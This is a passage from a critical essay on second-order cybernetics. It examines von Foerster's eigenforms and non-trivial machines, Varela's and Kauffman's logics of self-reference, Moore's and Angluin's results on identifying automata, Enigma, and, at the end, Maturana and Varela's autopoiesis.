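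The last example is the sentence "This sentence has … letters", which must be completed with a number word that makes it true. The other words have 22 letters. "Thirty-one" adds nine, which makes 31, and "thirty-three" adds eleven, which makes 33, so there are two solutions. Von Foerster found them by trial and error, but we can also treat the puzzle as a recursion by writing in any number, counting the letters, and repeating with the new count. "Ten" leads to 25, then 32, then 31, where it stays. "Eleven" leads to 28 and then to 33, where it stays. With "consists of" in place of "has", the only solution is thirty-nine. With "is composed of" there is no solution, and the count alternates forever between 36 and 40 or between 39 and 41, depending on the starting number.

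### Where the derivation fails

The step that needs most care is the one where von Foerster replaces an endless expression with obs∞. Louis Kauffman, the mathematician who has done most to develop these ideas, gives an example in *Reflexivity and Eigenform* that shows why. Take the endless sum x = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …. Everything after the 1 is twice the whole sum, so x = 1 + 2x, and therefore x = −1. This is von Foerster's substitution with the operation "double and add one", which takes 1 to 3, 7, 15 and 31. The equation has a fixed point at −1, but nobody who keeps doubling and adding one gets there. Kauffman, in *Reflexivity and Eigenform*, traces the mistake to a term that we drop when we write "and so on", although it grows at every step. (He adds that −1 is a sensible answer in a computer that keeps only a fixed number of binary digits, where adding 1 to a row of ones gives zero.)

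So the substitution is safe only if the repetitions converge. *A Sharper Image* (2020), a paper sympathetic to von Foerster, warns that convergence "is not guaranteed" and depends on regularity conditions. In its own example, 1 + 1/x, repetition starting from 1 gives 2, 1.5, 1.667, 1.6 and 1.625, and converges to the golden ratio, about 1.618. The operation 4x(1 − x) also has a fixed point, at 0.75, but starting from 0.3 it gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and 0.088. For almost every start between 0 and 1, the values never settle.

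One standard way to guarantee convergence is to require that the operation bring any two values closer together by at least some fixed ratio, as halving does. The operation then has exactly one fixed point, and every starting value leads to it. But a child whose COORD worked like this would have only one object, and von Foerster needed several. He assumed at least three when he discussed how objects combine. With several stable fixed points, the starting value decides which one the child reaches, as "ten" and "eleven" did in the sentence about letters. He could truthfully say that the starting value matters only for this choice, but that is a weaker claim than the one in his paper.

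He also claimed that eigenvalues are always discrete, with gaps between them even if the starting values form a continuum. This would help explain why we see a ball and a chair and not a smooth range of things in between. He argued that after any small push away from an eigenvalue, the operation either brings the value back or carries it to another eigenvalue. But this assumes that the operation moves nearby values, and some operations don't. Under the identity operation, which leaves everything as it is, every number is a fixed point. Similarly, a chair on a level floor stays wherever you push it. His own example of differentiation is also an exception to his claim.

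An eigenvalue and its operator also don't imply each other, although von Foerster said they do. The number 2, for example, is a fixed point of both "halve and add one" and "square and subtract two". An observer who sees only what a creature's behaviour settles into therefore can't work out which operation produced it. This is a serious problem for the theory, because von Foerster described eigenvalues as the outward signs of operations that only the creature has access to.

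His rule for combining objects is that if Obs₁ and Obs₂ combine into Obs₃, and all three are eigenvalues, then applying COORD to Obs₃ gives the same result as applying it to Obs₁ and Obs₂ and combining the results. His example is that breaking pieces of chalk produces pieces of chalk. The rule is true but trivial, since COORD leaves all three unchanged. It also assumes that the combination is an eigenvalue, which is what we would want to know when we ask whether two things make up a third.

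The most important gap is that von Foerster said objects seem to reside exclusively in the subject's own experience, but S, the function that turns the child's movements into her sensations, depends on the ball she is holding. Suppose that she halves her pressure at each step and the ball's resistance adds one unit, so the pressure settles at 2. With a stiffer ball that adds three units, the pressure would settle at 6, although the child hasn't changed. The final pressure depends on the ball but not on her starting pressure. Kauffman's example of a brick wall fits this better than von Foerster's conclusion does. You can't walk through the wall by thinking about it differently, but a neutrino passes straight through, so whether the wall is a fixed point depends on both the wall and what meets it.

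All of this concerns operators in general. Von Foerster didn't specify COORD for the child or any other creature, and didn't explain how to measure it.

### A calculus for sentences about themselves

"This sentence has thirty-one letters" refers to itself and is true. "This sentence is false" also refers to itself, but if it is true it is false, and if it is false it is true. In 1975 Varela published a calculus that could accommodate sentences like the second. Von Foerster took the calculus as evidence that a theory can apply to itself without contradiction.

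Varela built on *Laws of Form*, a 1969 book by George Spencer-Brown, who tried to derive logic from the single act of drawing a distinction, such as a circle that separates inside from outside. The notation has one mark, which Kauffman types as a pair of angle brackets, and there are two rules:

- Two marks side by side equal one mark: <><> = <>.
- A mark inside a mark equals a blank: <<>> = (nothing).

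For example, <<><>> has two marks side by side inside a third. The inner two reduce to one, leaving <<>>, which reduces to a blank. The notation becomes ordinary logic if the mark means "true", the blank means "false", brackets around something mean "not", and things side by side are joined by "or". Then <a>b means "not a, or b", which is the same as "if a, then b".

Spencer-Brown also considered expressions that contain themselves, such as f = <f>. If f is the mark, then <f> is <<>>, which is blank. If f is blank, then <f> is the mark. So neither value works, and this is the liar sentence in another notation. Varela (1979), in *The Extended Calculus of Indications Interpreted as a Three-Valued Logic*, reports that he had found Spencer-Brown's calculus inconsistent once it includes such expressions, and had therefore added a third value, which he called autonomous or self-referring. "Not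 autonomous" is again autonomous, and "or" works as follows:

| p or q | q true | q false | q autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p true** | true | true | true |
| **p false** | true | false | autonomous |
| **p autonomous** | true | autonomous | autonomous |

The liar sentence J must satisfy J = not J, and it does when its value is "autonomous". Varela showed that his axioms are consistent and that they are enough to derive every identity that holds in the tables.

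Kauffman (1999), in *Virtual Logic*, explains that Varela's logic gives up the law of the excluded middle, which says that "J or not J" is true whatever J is. In ordinary logic, this law leads to a contradiction when J equals not J. We can replace not J with J to get "J or J", which is just J, so J is true. But J equals not J, which is false, so true equals false. In Varela's logic "J or not J" is autonomous, so the proof stops at its first step.

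Varela says his tables are identical to those the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, with "undefined" as the third value, and that the real difference lies in his own rule for deriving one expression from another. The name "autonomous" is too broad, because the value applies only to sentences that can't be settled as true or false. The sentence with thirty-one letters refers to itself but is true, so it doesn't have this value.

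Varela acknowledged that the third value deals with self-reference only "in a very loose way". He also tried adding statements of the form "the value of p is autonomous". His table makes such a statement autonomous even when p is some other statement, so it isn't about itself. He called this result highly unpalatable, but it is hard to avoid. If such statements could be true when they are right, someone could write "This sentence is either false or autonomous", and none of the three values would fit it.

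James Flagg's proposal, which Kauffman adopts, keeps two values by changing the rule for substitution. You may exchange J for not J only if you do so everywhere in the text at once. "J or not J" then becomes "not J or J", which is still true, and the paradox doesn't arise. Kauffman concludes that Varela's calculus is excellent but that Spencer-Brown's didn't need repairing. He suggests that nothing need be lost, but we can no longer take for granted that we can replace one thing with its equal in a single place.

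Kauffman also interprets J as a sequence in time (true, false, true, false), as in a door buzzer, where "on" switches the current off and "off" switches it on. The buzzer is a process, not a paradox, and at any moment "J or not J" is true. The pair 2.4452 and 0.4643 behaves the same way. *Where George Spencer-Brown went wrong*, a critique of the book, concludes that only a sequential reading of self-containing expressions is reasonable, and uses a three-valued logic to refute the indeterminacy that Spencer-Brown inferred from them.

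Von Foerster didn't really need the calculus, since a theory doesn't deny its own truth just by covering its author. Varela's work would matter to a theory that did deny its own truth, but a third value would not make that theory any more believable.

### Does every process have a fixed point?

Kauffman calls a fixed point of this kind an eigenform, and he generalised the idea beyond numbers. In *Reflexivity and Eigenform* he writes O(A) = A, where O is the observer and A is the object. He interprets this as a minimal description of an object that keeps its form when the observer acts on it. He then treats A as the unknown and asks what an observer of a given kind could observe.

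His simplest example is an operation F that draws a box around whatever you give it. Repeating F forever gives an infinite nest of boxes, and drawing one more box around the outside changes nothing. He imagines a reader objecting that this works only if the boxes grow inward, because the extra box makes a difference if they pile up outward. He accepts this, and also says that the infinite nest exists only in the imagination. *Eigenforms and Quantum Physics* (2011) uses "eigenform" for the result and "eigenbehaviour" for the process that leads to it, whereas von Foerster used "eigenbehaviour" for the result.

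Unlike the boxes, some recursions never settle on a single form. In *EigenForm*, Kauffman discusses a sequence from the mathematician John Conway that begins 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221. Each line is what you say when you read the previous one aloud: "one one", then "two ones", then "one two, one one". In the limit, the sequence cycles through three infinite strings, each describing the one before it. Kauffman counts the three strings together as the eigenform and compares them to three people who each describe one of the others and may reach an agreement. The string 22 is an ordinary fixed point, because it consists of two twos, but you never reach it from 1.

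He also has a proof that needs no infinite repetition. Suppose that every element of some domain can act on every other element, and that every operation on the domain corresponds to one of its elements. He calls this a reflexive domain. Computer programs are roughly like this, since a program can take another program, or itself, as input. Given any operation F, define an element G by the rule

Gx = F(xx),

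where xx means x acting on itself. Now put G in place of x. The result is GG = F(GG), so GG is a fixed point of F. According to *Mathematical Work of Francisco Varela*, this gives us Varela's autonomous states by construction, while he had to assume them as axioms.

The proof is correct, but the fixed point it gives us may lie outside the domain where the operation started. For example, "add one" has no fixed point among the whole numbers, but it has one among programs, namely a program that runs itself, adds one to the result and so never returns. If F is "not", the same two lines become Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. This is a contradiction if we insist that everything is true or false, and an eigenform if we don't. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) accepts that the fixed point may lie in "a newly created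 domain".

Kauffman acknowledges the difficulty in *Eigenform* (2007), where he calls it "enlightening and frustrating" that at the abstract level every recursion has a fixed point. It is frustrating because a claim that holds of every process tells us nothing about a particular one. If the child's squeezing settles down, her object is the fixed point. If her grip keeps alternating between tight and loose, the object is the alternation, and if it never repeats, we can take the endless process itself as the fixed point. No observation could therefore count against the claim that her object is a fixed point.

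*Thinking in Eigenbehaviors as a Transdisciplinary Approach* presents the concept's "universal applicability" as a strong argument for applying it across the sciences and humanities. That would be a good argument for a notation such as arithmetic, which is useful everywhere without making predictions. But von Foerster used the formalism to support a claim about what objects are, and a formalism that supports such a claim has to exclude some possibilities.

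We can make the fixed-point description of observing rule something out by specifying the domain in advance and asking whether the process reaches its fixed point from where it starts. For example, the claim "This grip, in newtons, will return to the same value within a second after a disturbance" could be false. Reflective oracles, devices in agent foundations for reasoning about programs that consult the same device, also rely on a fixed point, but a theorem guarantees that one exists within a stated range of probabilities. Quantum physics goes further, because physicists specify the operator and calculate its eigenvalues before they measure. For hydrogen, the eigenvalues are the energies the atom's electron can have, and they match the light the atom gives off. Von Foerster borrowed this vocabulary but had no operator to calculate with.

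### Markov blankets and measurement

In *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, Chris Fields, Donald Hoffman and two colleagues try to connect eigenforms with theories that have more specific operators. They separate an agent from the world it observes and acts on, whereas Kauffman's reflexive system has no outside. For them, an eigenform is an observation that stays the same in the long run under some class of actions, and an eigenbehaviour is an action that keeps it the same. For example, you keep seeing a coffee cup if you turn it in your hand, but not if you throw it at the wall.

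They compare this with the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced and the neuroscientist Karl Friston applied to living things. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that stands between two parts of a system. Once you know the state of the blanket, knowing more about one part tells you nothing more about the other:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

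A pilot flying by instruments is an approximate example. If you know what all the dials show and how all the controls are set, knowing what the pilot is thinking won't improve your forecast of the weather outside. For the child, the blanket would be her senses and muscles. Fields and colleagues place eigenforms on this boundary and compare them to icons on a computer screen, which let the user do certain things and hide how the machine does them.

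They argue that eigenforms and blankets are both inevitable. Kauffman proves that every reflexive system has an eigenform, and by their account a blanket appears whenever a theorist divides a random system into parts. They also recognise that the proof doesn't show which eigenforms are inevitable. The mathematics of blankets has the same gap. As they say, a theorist can move the boundary without changing how the whole system behaves, so the mathematics doesn't explain why we draw it around the child and not around the child and the ball together.

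To close it, they add consequences. An agent perceives, decides and acts, and its fitness is the probability that this loop continues. They define the expected fitness of a percept x, given the last decision g and the state of the world w, as

EF(x | g, w) = Σ F(x, g′, w′) · D(x, g; g′) · A(g, w; w′).

Here D is the probability that the agent decides on g′ next, A is the probability that the world moves to state w′, and F is the fitness of the resulting situation. The sum runs over all possible next decisions and states. So a perceived cup is a summary of what is likely to happen to you if you treat it as a cup. Since an action can affect how you later deal with other things (cutting your hand with a kitchen knife can make it harder to type), one icon also carries information about others.

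This improves on COORD because it distinguishes stable patterns that help a creature survive from those that don't. Fields and colleagues also allow that the icons that finite organisms use only approximate eigenforms, and one could measure how good the approximation is. But someone would have to find F, D and A for an actual animal, and the paper isn't consistent about F. It defines fitness as a probability but later lets it go to infinity, although a probability can't exceed 1.

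The most concrete evidence they cite is a set of computer simulations from 2010, in which agents that chose according to the true state of the world generally died out when competing with agents that chose according to expected fitness. They also cite a theorem that this happens for nearly all possible fitness functions. They conclude that perception doesn't encode the structure of a world that exists independently of observers. Suppose that an animal dies from too little water or too much. An animal that sees only "good" or "bad" may well do better than one that sees only "less" or "more". But it can still infer from "good" that the amount is somewhere in the middle. The simulations also need a true amount of water, which the experimenters set. They can therefore show that useful perception differs from accurate perception, but not that there is nothing to perceive accurately.

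Friston's approach has produced predictions, including some that Fields and colleagues mention about how brains are organised and how organisms develop. These come from his model of how an agent revises its expectations or acts to change what it perceives. It isn't clear that eigenforms add any further predictions.

Another group of papers connects eigenforms to statistics. *Jacob's Ladder and Scientific Ontologies* (2013) replaces von Foerster's eigenbehaviours with "eigen-solutions", and the 2010 paper on cognitive constructivism links these to sharp hypotheses, which state an exact value or equation, such as that two masses are equal. If objects are precise and stable solutions, the laws about them should be exact, and we can ask how well data support an exact law. This is hard to answer in Bayesian statistics, which starts with probabilities and updates them on evidence, because if we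 spread our initial probability smoothly over a range of values, any exact value starts with probability zero, and no amount of data can raise it.

This does give the idea measurable content, but the data test the exact law, not von Foerster's account of objects. If two masses turn out to be equal to ten decimal places, that is equally consistent with the view that masses are stable results of what physicists do and the view that the masses were equal before there were any physicists.

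*Jacob's Ladder* also mentions prices, which economists often treat as fixed points of supply and demand. Suppose farmers decide how much to plant from last year's price, so that a high price leads to a large harvest and then a low price. If next year's price is 9 − 0.5p, where p is this year's price, then a price of 4 is followed by 7, 5.5 and 6.25, and the price settles at 6. If the rule is 15 − 1.5p, the fixed point is again 6, but a price of 5 is followed by 7.5, 3.75, 9.4 and 0.9, moving further from 6 each year. The fixed point is useful here because an economist can estimate the rule from past harvests and forecast whether the price will settle, and the forecast can turn out to be wrong. Someone could test the child and the ball in the same way, by recording her grip, estimating how each squeeze depends on the last, and then swapping the ball for a stiffer one to see whether her grip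 settles where the estimate puts it.

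## Are machines with a history unpredictable in principle?

Estimating how each squeeze of the ball depends on the last means working out a rule from the behaviour it produces. Von Foerster thought this was hopeless for most things worth studying, including people, because what they do now depends on what has happened to them before. From 1970 on, he argued this using two kinds of imaginary machine.

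A trivial machine's output depends only on its present input. One of Heinz von Foerster's examples adds 2 to its input, so 5 always produces 7, no matter how much time has passed. A non-trivial machine also has an internal state that changes with its past inputs. Its output depends on both the input and the state, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times.

### A machine to run by hand

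A very small example comes from von Foerster (1984), in *Principles of Self-Organization*. The machine has two states, I and II, and its inputs are letters. The table covers three of his four letters. (The runs he describes fix every entry except what A does to state II, which here is nothing.)

| Input | In state I | In state II |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | gives 0, stays in I | gives 1, stays in II |
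| **U** | gives 1, stays in I | gives 0, stays in II |
| **S** | gives 1, goes to II | gives 0, goes to I |

If the machine starts in state I and someone types USA, U gives 1, S gives 1 and switches the machine to state II, and A then gives 1. If it starts in state II, the same letters give 000, which von Foerster put down to "different political persuasions". An observer who starts with the machine in state I and types only A and U gets 0 for every A and 1 for every U, and will probably think the machine is trivial until she types S twice and gets 1, then 0.

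Nizami (2020) points out in *Glanville's 'Black Box'* that engineers already had machines of this type. George Mealy described them in 1955 as a way to design switching circuits. A year later, the mathematician Edward Moore studied a similar type, whose output depends only on its state, and asked how much an experimenter could learn about such a machine without opening it.

### Counting the machines

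To specify a machine with |X| inputs, |Y| outputs and |Z| states, you fill in one entry for each pair of an input and a state, so there are |X| · |Z| entries. Each entry names one of |Y| outputs and one of |Z| next states, which gives |Y| · |Z| possibilities. The number of tables is therefore

(|Y| · |Z|)^(|X| · |Z|).

There are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible machines of the same size as the three-letter machine. With four inputs, four outputs and four states, there are 16¹⁶, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, while there are only 4⁴ = 256 trivial machines with four inputs and four outputs.

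Ross Ashby built a machine of this size. In a message posted by Ison (2013) in *Anecdotes*, the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby remembers an aluminium box with two switches and two lights, which allow four settings and four patterns of light. Umpleby says Ashby spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work out his own box. In von Foerster's version, Ashby gave the box to graduate students, who were still working on it at six the next morning, "pale and green". Ashby then told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities.

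That number is far too large for four inputs, four outputs and four states. Von Foerster's other figures, from a lecture in honour of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, are mostly too small. He gave 6.3 × 10⁵⁷, or 4⁹⁶, for a machine with 24 states. This counts the ways to assign outputs but leaves out the next states, and the full count is 96⁹⁶, about 2 × 10¹⁹⁰. His figure for 256 states, 2²⁰⁴⁸, also leaves out the next states, and he rounded it to 10⁶²⁰, although it is closer to 10⁶¹⁶.

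He stopped at 256 states because he thought any more would be redundant, since the machine acts as a trivial machine in each state and there are only 256 of those. But two states that give the same outputs can still lead to different outputs later. Take a box with one button and a lamp that lights on every third press. There are only two trivial machines with one input and two outputs, "always dark" and "always lit", yet the box needs three states to keep track of the presses. So there is no limit to the number of useful states, or to the number of machines.

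The count also includes many tables that behave identically. Four states can be labelled in 24 ways that an observer could not tell apart. The smallest case, with two inputs, two outputs and two states, has 256 tables. If every machine starts in its first state, these produce only 148 different behaviours, and 112 of the tables amount to trivial machines.

### Does the number matter?

Von Foerster shifted between three claims: that there are too many possible machines to search, that no finite test can identify a machine if it may have any number of states, and that machines with a history are unpredictable in principle.

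He supported the claim about searching by imagining a computer that checks one candidate machine every microsecond. He was right that it could not check all 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ candidates in the age of the universe, and he called such problems "transcomputational", meaning beyond any possible computation. Glanville (2003), in *Machines of Wonder and Elephants that Float through Air*, adds that the limit he had in mind, an estimate of what the earth could have computed in its lifetime, gives a sense of scale but is not exact. Ashby's box is well within that limit. At one table per microsecond, the search would take about 585,000 years, and a million computers could finish it in about seven months.

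An observer can rule out many candidates at once. If each yes-or-no question halves the remaining candidates, 64 questions are enough to pick out one from 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Pressing a switch on Ashby's box can produce any of four light patterns, so one press can give as much information as two questions, and in the best case about thirty presses would be enough.

The three-letter machine shows how this works. Suppose you know only that it has at most two states. If it starts in state I, typing S three times gives 1, 0, 1. Since the outputs differ, the machine must have been in different states, and S must switch between them. The output of S therefore shows which state the machine was in when S was typed. Typing A and then S shows both what A gave and which state it left the machine in. The whole sequence SSSASASUSUS gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and those eleven presses settle all six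 entries in the table.

Some machines are much harder to identify but still easy to predict. A lock with ten keys and a six-digit code needs only about seven states, but there are a million possible codes, and trying a wrong one reveals almost nothing about the right one. Yet if you predict that the lock will stay shut when someone enters a random code, you will be wrong only about once in a million tries.

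### Moore's experiments and Angluin's learner

Moore assumed a deterministic machine with finitely many states and an experimenter who chooses the inputs and records the outputs but cannot look inside. He proved that no finite experiment can single out one such machine from all the others, because some other machine would have produced the same record but would behave differently later. For example, the other machine might count its inputs and change its behaviour after the thousandth.

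He also proved that a finite experiment is enough if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states, the machine can get from any state to any other, and any two states can be told apart. The three-letter machine meets these conditions, so the eleven presses worked.

So von Foerster is right that no finite test can identify a machine when the number of states is unlimited, but the same is true of trivial machines. He said that four trials would identify a machine that swaps the letters A, B, C and D for one another (three are enough, since only one letter is then left). But this assumes that the observer already knows the machine is trivial, because four trials can't rule out a state that has not changed yet. Glanville writes that with a non-trivial machine there can never be "the certainty associated with the Trivial Machine", and cites Wittgenstein's point that something that has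 always happened may not happen next time, but that point applies to trivial machines too.

Moore's best-known result is that in some machines, any two states can be told apart by some experiment, but no single experiment always reveals the starting state. His example has four states and two inputs, 0 and 1. Picture a lamp that is lit only in state 4, and suppose it is dark, so the state is 1, 2 or 3. Input 0 takes states 1 and 3 to 4 and state 2 to 1, so no later test can tell you whether you started in 1 or 3. Input 1 takes states 1 and 2 to 3 and state 3 to 4, so no later test can tell you whether you started in 1 or 2. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's principle, since choosing one measurement rules out another.

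This limit is real, and it clearly illustrates the participation claim, because the experimenter's act changes what she is studying. But it limits only what she can know about the machine's past. After pressing 0, she knows that the machine is in state 4 if the lamp is lit and state 1 if it is dark. With Moore's table, she can predict everything it will do from then on.

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm that learns how a machine behaves without knowing in advance how many states the machine has. The learner can run any sequence of inputs from the same starting state. It can also propose a table to a teacher, who either accepts the table or gives a sequence on which it fails.

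For the three-letter machine, starting in state I, the learner first tries each letter and gets 0 for A, 1 for U and 1 for S. Then she repeats these three tests after each letter. After A or U the results are the same, so she assumes the state is too. After S they are 1, 0, 0, so she has found a new state. She tests what each letter does from there, and after 21 short runs she proposes the correct table. In general, the work grows as a polynomial in the number of states, the number of inputs and the length of the teacher's longest correction, while the number of tables grows faster than exponentially.

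This is consistent with Moore's result, because the learner has a reset button and a teacher, which his experimenter lacked. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later showed how to do without the reset button if every state can be reached from every other. The teacher is harder to replace. Angluin suggested testing the proposed table on random sequences instead. If the table passes enough of these tests, it is probably wrong only rarely on sequences chosen the same way. We can predict the lock to the same extent.

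### Is the machine unpredictable in principle?

Von Foerster's machines are deterministic, so anyone who knows the table and the present state can predict every output. He said so himself, and in 1972 he wrote only that such machines are unpredictable "for all practical reasons". In the Luhmann lecture he went further and said that the problem of analysing them is unsolvable in principle. He then announced that he would demonstrate only an easier version, the argument from large numbers, and concluded from it that "our ignorance is fundamental". (The printed list of properties calls non-trivial machines "analytically determinable", which must be a slip. For machines whose number of states has a known limit, the slip is closer to the truth than the argument.)

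He also compared the problem to the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but his proof concerns machines with an unlimited tape. A machine with four inputs and four states has only sixteen input-state combinations, so if you wire its output back to its input, it must start repeating itself within sixteen steps. In the same lecture, von Foerster said that such loops settle into eigenbehaviours that let us predict a machine without knowing how it works.

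Von Foerster's 1970 article on animal behaviour uses a non-trivial machine to make a good prediction. A rat in a Y-shaped maze has eight possible states. In states 1 to 4 it turns left and gets a shock, which moves it up one state. In states 5 to 8 it turns right, gets food, and stays in the same state. If we don't know which state it starts in, the chance that it turns right is 4/8 on the first run, 5/8 on the second and 6/8 on the third, and from the fifth run on it always turns right. Psychologists who ignore internal states would treat these rising chances as a basic law of learning, but von Foerster derived them from a deterministic table and an unknown starting state.

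### What breaking Enigma shows

In *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas*, Fischer (2013) argues that the non-trivial machine has the same form as Enigma, Germany's Second World War cipher machine. He describes the research as informal and speculative, including his suggestion that von Foerster got the idea from Enigma by way of Turing and Ashby. Fischer (2014) explains the comparison in *Circular causality and indeterminism in machines for design*. When the operator presses a letter key, current runs through a set of wired rotors and a lamp shows another letter. Each keystroke also turns the first rotor by one place, and after 26 keystrokes the second one moves as well, as in a car's mileage counter. The rotor positions are the machine's internal state.

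The comparison is sound, but Enigma is an especially orderly non-trivial machine. The rotors move in the same way whichever key the operator presses, so its next state does not depend on the input, only on the fact that there was one. (Von Foerster's definition also wavered, as Fischer notes. In 1970 and 1984 the next state depended on the previous state and input, and in 1972 on the previous output.)

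The army's Enigma used three rotors chosen from a set of five (Pommerening 1999, *The Enigma*). That gives 60 possible orders, each with 17,576 starting positions. A plugboard with ten cables, each swapping a pair of letters, multiplied the number of settings by about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, to a total of about 1.6 × 10²⁰. This is more than eight times the number of tables for Ashby's box. Allied codebreakers still read Enigma traffic on what Crypto Museum's *Enigma* calls an unprecedented scale.

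They could do this because they knew what kind of machine it was and how people used it. *Enigma machine*, an encyclopaedia article, dates the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski's breakthrough to around December 1932. He worked out the wiring of the rotors using key lists that French intelligence had bought from a German clerk. He also knew that operators enciphered the three-letter key of each message twice, so the first and fourth letters of a message stood for the same letter. Later, British codebreakers guessed likely phrases in a message and ruled out most of the positions where those phrases could appear, because Enigma never turned a letter into itself.

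The army's rules also helped. *enigma design flaws* mentions, among the army's procedural errors, a rule against using a rotor in the same position on two consecutive days. This cut the 60 possible rotor orders to 32 for anyone who knew the previous day's order.

The number of settings alone therefore did not protect the Enigma machine. But Rejewski used stolen documents, so the case doesn't show that an observer with only inputs and outputs could have broken it. Modern ciphers have the same general form, and nobody has published a practical way to predict the best of them. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that learning finite-state machines from random examples, without choosing the inputs, is as hard as breaking some widely used codes. Von Foerster could have used this result to support a claim that some machines are unpredictable in practice to an observer who only watches.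 The result rests on assumptions about which computations are hard, not on the number of possible tables.

### Can anyone see inside the Black Box?

Engineers call a device a black box when they study it from outside, usually because they can't or don't want to open it. Ashby pointed out that an electrical box and a mechanical one can behave identically under any number of tests. Experiments can therefore reveal at most how a box behaves, not which of many possible mechanisms it contains. This limit holds in principle, but it doesn't stop us from predicting the behaviour.

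Glanville went further and, as Nizami recounts, held that the Black Box is an idea observers use to explain what they see, and that it has no inside to open. An observer who finds a rule for the box "whitens" it. The box can equally be said to whiten its observer, and the two together form a new box that is black to anyone outside it. In 2003 Glanville treated the non-trivial machine as a variant of the Black Box and explained that von Foerster valued it because we have to keep learning if the world can always surprise us.

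Nizami objects that Glanville was inconsistent. Glanville's 1982 account let an outside observer reach past the first observer and test the inner box directly, but by his 2009 account the box and its first observer formed a sealed unit. Nizami explains the change by saying that Glanville first treated both as trivial machines, which testing doesn't change, and later as non-trivial ones. He adds that a non-trivial machine consists of two trivial ones, a rule for the output and a rule for the next state. So there are always white boxes inside a black one, even if nobody can take them out.

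This is a useful correction to Glanville, because it gives the box an inside again. But two trivial machines in a row make another trivial machine, since adding 2 and then doubling is still a fixed rule. A non-trivial machine needs memory, something that carries its state from one step to the next. Nizami also says that two non-trivial machines joined together must be non-trivial. Enigma is a counterexample. If you type a message into one machine and its output into a second with the same settings, the second returns the original letters every time, so the pair is trivial. Similarly, an outsider may find two people easier to predict together than either one alone.

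### Are people non-trivial machines?

Von Foerster wanted the distinction mainly for people. He called schools "trivialization institutes", where a child learns to answer "six" to two times three, not "green" or "that's how old I am". When a pupil says that Napoleon was born seven years before the Declaration of Independence, the teacher marks him wrong because the expected answer was 1769. Umpleby recalls that von Foerster saw threats of force as another way to trivialise people.

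Fischer objects that the machine is a crude model for this. Its inputs, outputs and states are fixed from the start, so a machine built to answer sums with numbers can never answer "green". People can take in new kinds of input and give new kinds of answer. The objection is strong against a machine with four lights but weaker against the general idea, because a machine's outputs could include every possible sentence. Fischer himself thinks engineers could build machines whose range of inputs and outputs changes.

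Von Foerster has a worse problem. If people are non-trivial machines, they are deterministic, and someone who knew their table and state could predict everything they will do. His model therefore doesn't support human freedom, although he used it to defend people against those who would control them.

It does support a more modest conclusion, that we cannot compile a complete table of anyone's behaviour. Moore's experimenter and Angluin's learner succeed under conditions that don't hold for people. We know of no limit on the number of states a person can be in, we can't return a person to an earlier state to try a different question, and every question may change the person who answers it. But we can predict a great deal about people without a complete table. Von Foerster pointed out that his audience had all turned up promptly at nine o'clock, although no one understood how their brains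 worked.

His advice to teachers doesn't depend on whether people are unpredictable. He held that we choose how to treat other people and are responsible for that choice. We can treat people well or badly whether or not they are predictable. The pupil who dated Napoleon's birth by the Declaration of Independence deserved credit because his answer was correct.

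## What is autopoiesis, and has it been simulated or built?

The designer of von Foerster's machines chooses their inputs, outputs and states. Maturana and Varela, two Chilean biologists who visited his laboratory, wanted to know what kind of machine a bacterium is, given that it has no designer. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), which includes the English version of an essay they wrote in 1972, they answered that it is a machine that keeps producing its own parts and boundary. They named this autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making".

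Maturana came to the problem when medical students he taught in Santiago kept asking him what living things had acquired when life began and had retained ever since. He could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but to know when the list was complete, he would already have needed to know what a living thing was. Randall Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, finds that scientists usually answer "What is life?" with a list, either of ingredients or of typical activities such as metabolism and growth. Maturana wanted a single arrangement that would explain the activities.

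### Organisation, structure and closure

The theory rests on a distinction between a system's organisation and its structure. The organisation consists of the relations that make the system the kind of thing it is. The structure consists of the actual parts and relations that realise it in a particular case. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch share few parts, but they have the same organisation because in both, something swings or vibrates at a steady rate and something else counts the beats. A clockmaker can replace every wheel and still have a clock, but if she removes only the wheels that do the counting, the remaining parts no longer make up a clock, even though most of the originals are still there.

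For Maturana and Varela, a living thing is a network of processes that produce components. Through their interactions, the components must keep regenerating the network that produced them, and they must also set it apart from its surroundings as a distinct thing in space. A car fails both conditions, since its parts came from factories and driving it doesn't make more of them. Maturana and Varela call machines that produce something other than themselves "allopoietic."

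Operational closure is the property of a network whose processes depend on and produce one another. An operationally closed network can still exchange material with its surroundings. The diagram of a cell at the front of the book has arrows crossing the boundary, and its caption describes this openness to material as necessary. A bacterium, for example, soon stops producing anything without food.

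This helps explain one of the odder claims in the book, that autopoietic machines "do not have inputs or outputs". Living things still take in food, but what happens to sugar inside a yeast cell depends on enzymes that the cell made. A brewer can still treat sugar as the input and alcohol as the output. Maturana and Varela accept this, and add that the brewer is then describing the yeast as part of a larger machine, in this case a brewery.

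Maturana and Varela treat purposes the same way. Wiener had left open who interprets a system's behaviour as directed toward a goal. They say that observers do, and they call living things "purposeless systems". When we say that the heart's function is to pump blood, we relate the heart to the whole animal as we observe it, but the muscle contracts whether or not anyone does this. Maturana and Varela don't quite keep to this rule, though, because they also write that a component's role in the autopoiesis defines it as a component, and it is hard to see what a role could be if not a function.

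### A cell, a crystal and some awkward cases

In a cell, DNA specifies which proteins the cell makes. Some of these proteins copy the DNA, some help to build further proteins, and others make the fatty molecules of the membrane. Small molecules speed the reactions up or slow them down. The membrane keeps everything close enough together to react. If you start from any of these and ask what produced it, you eventually come back to where you started. DNA has no privileged place in this circle, and Maturana and Varela thought it misleading to say that DNA "codes" for anything, because coding is something that human designers do. (Biochemists lose little if they give up the word. The same three letters of DNA go with the same amino acid whatever we call the relation.)

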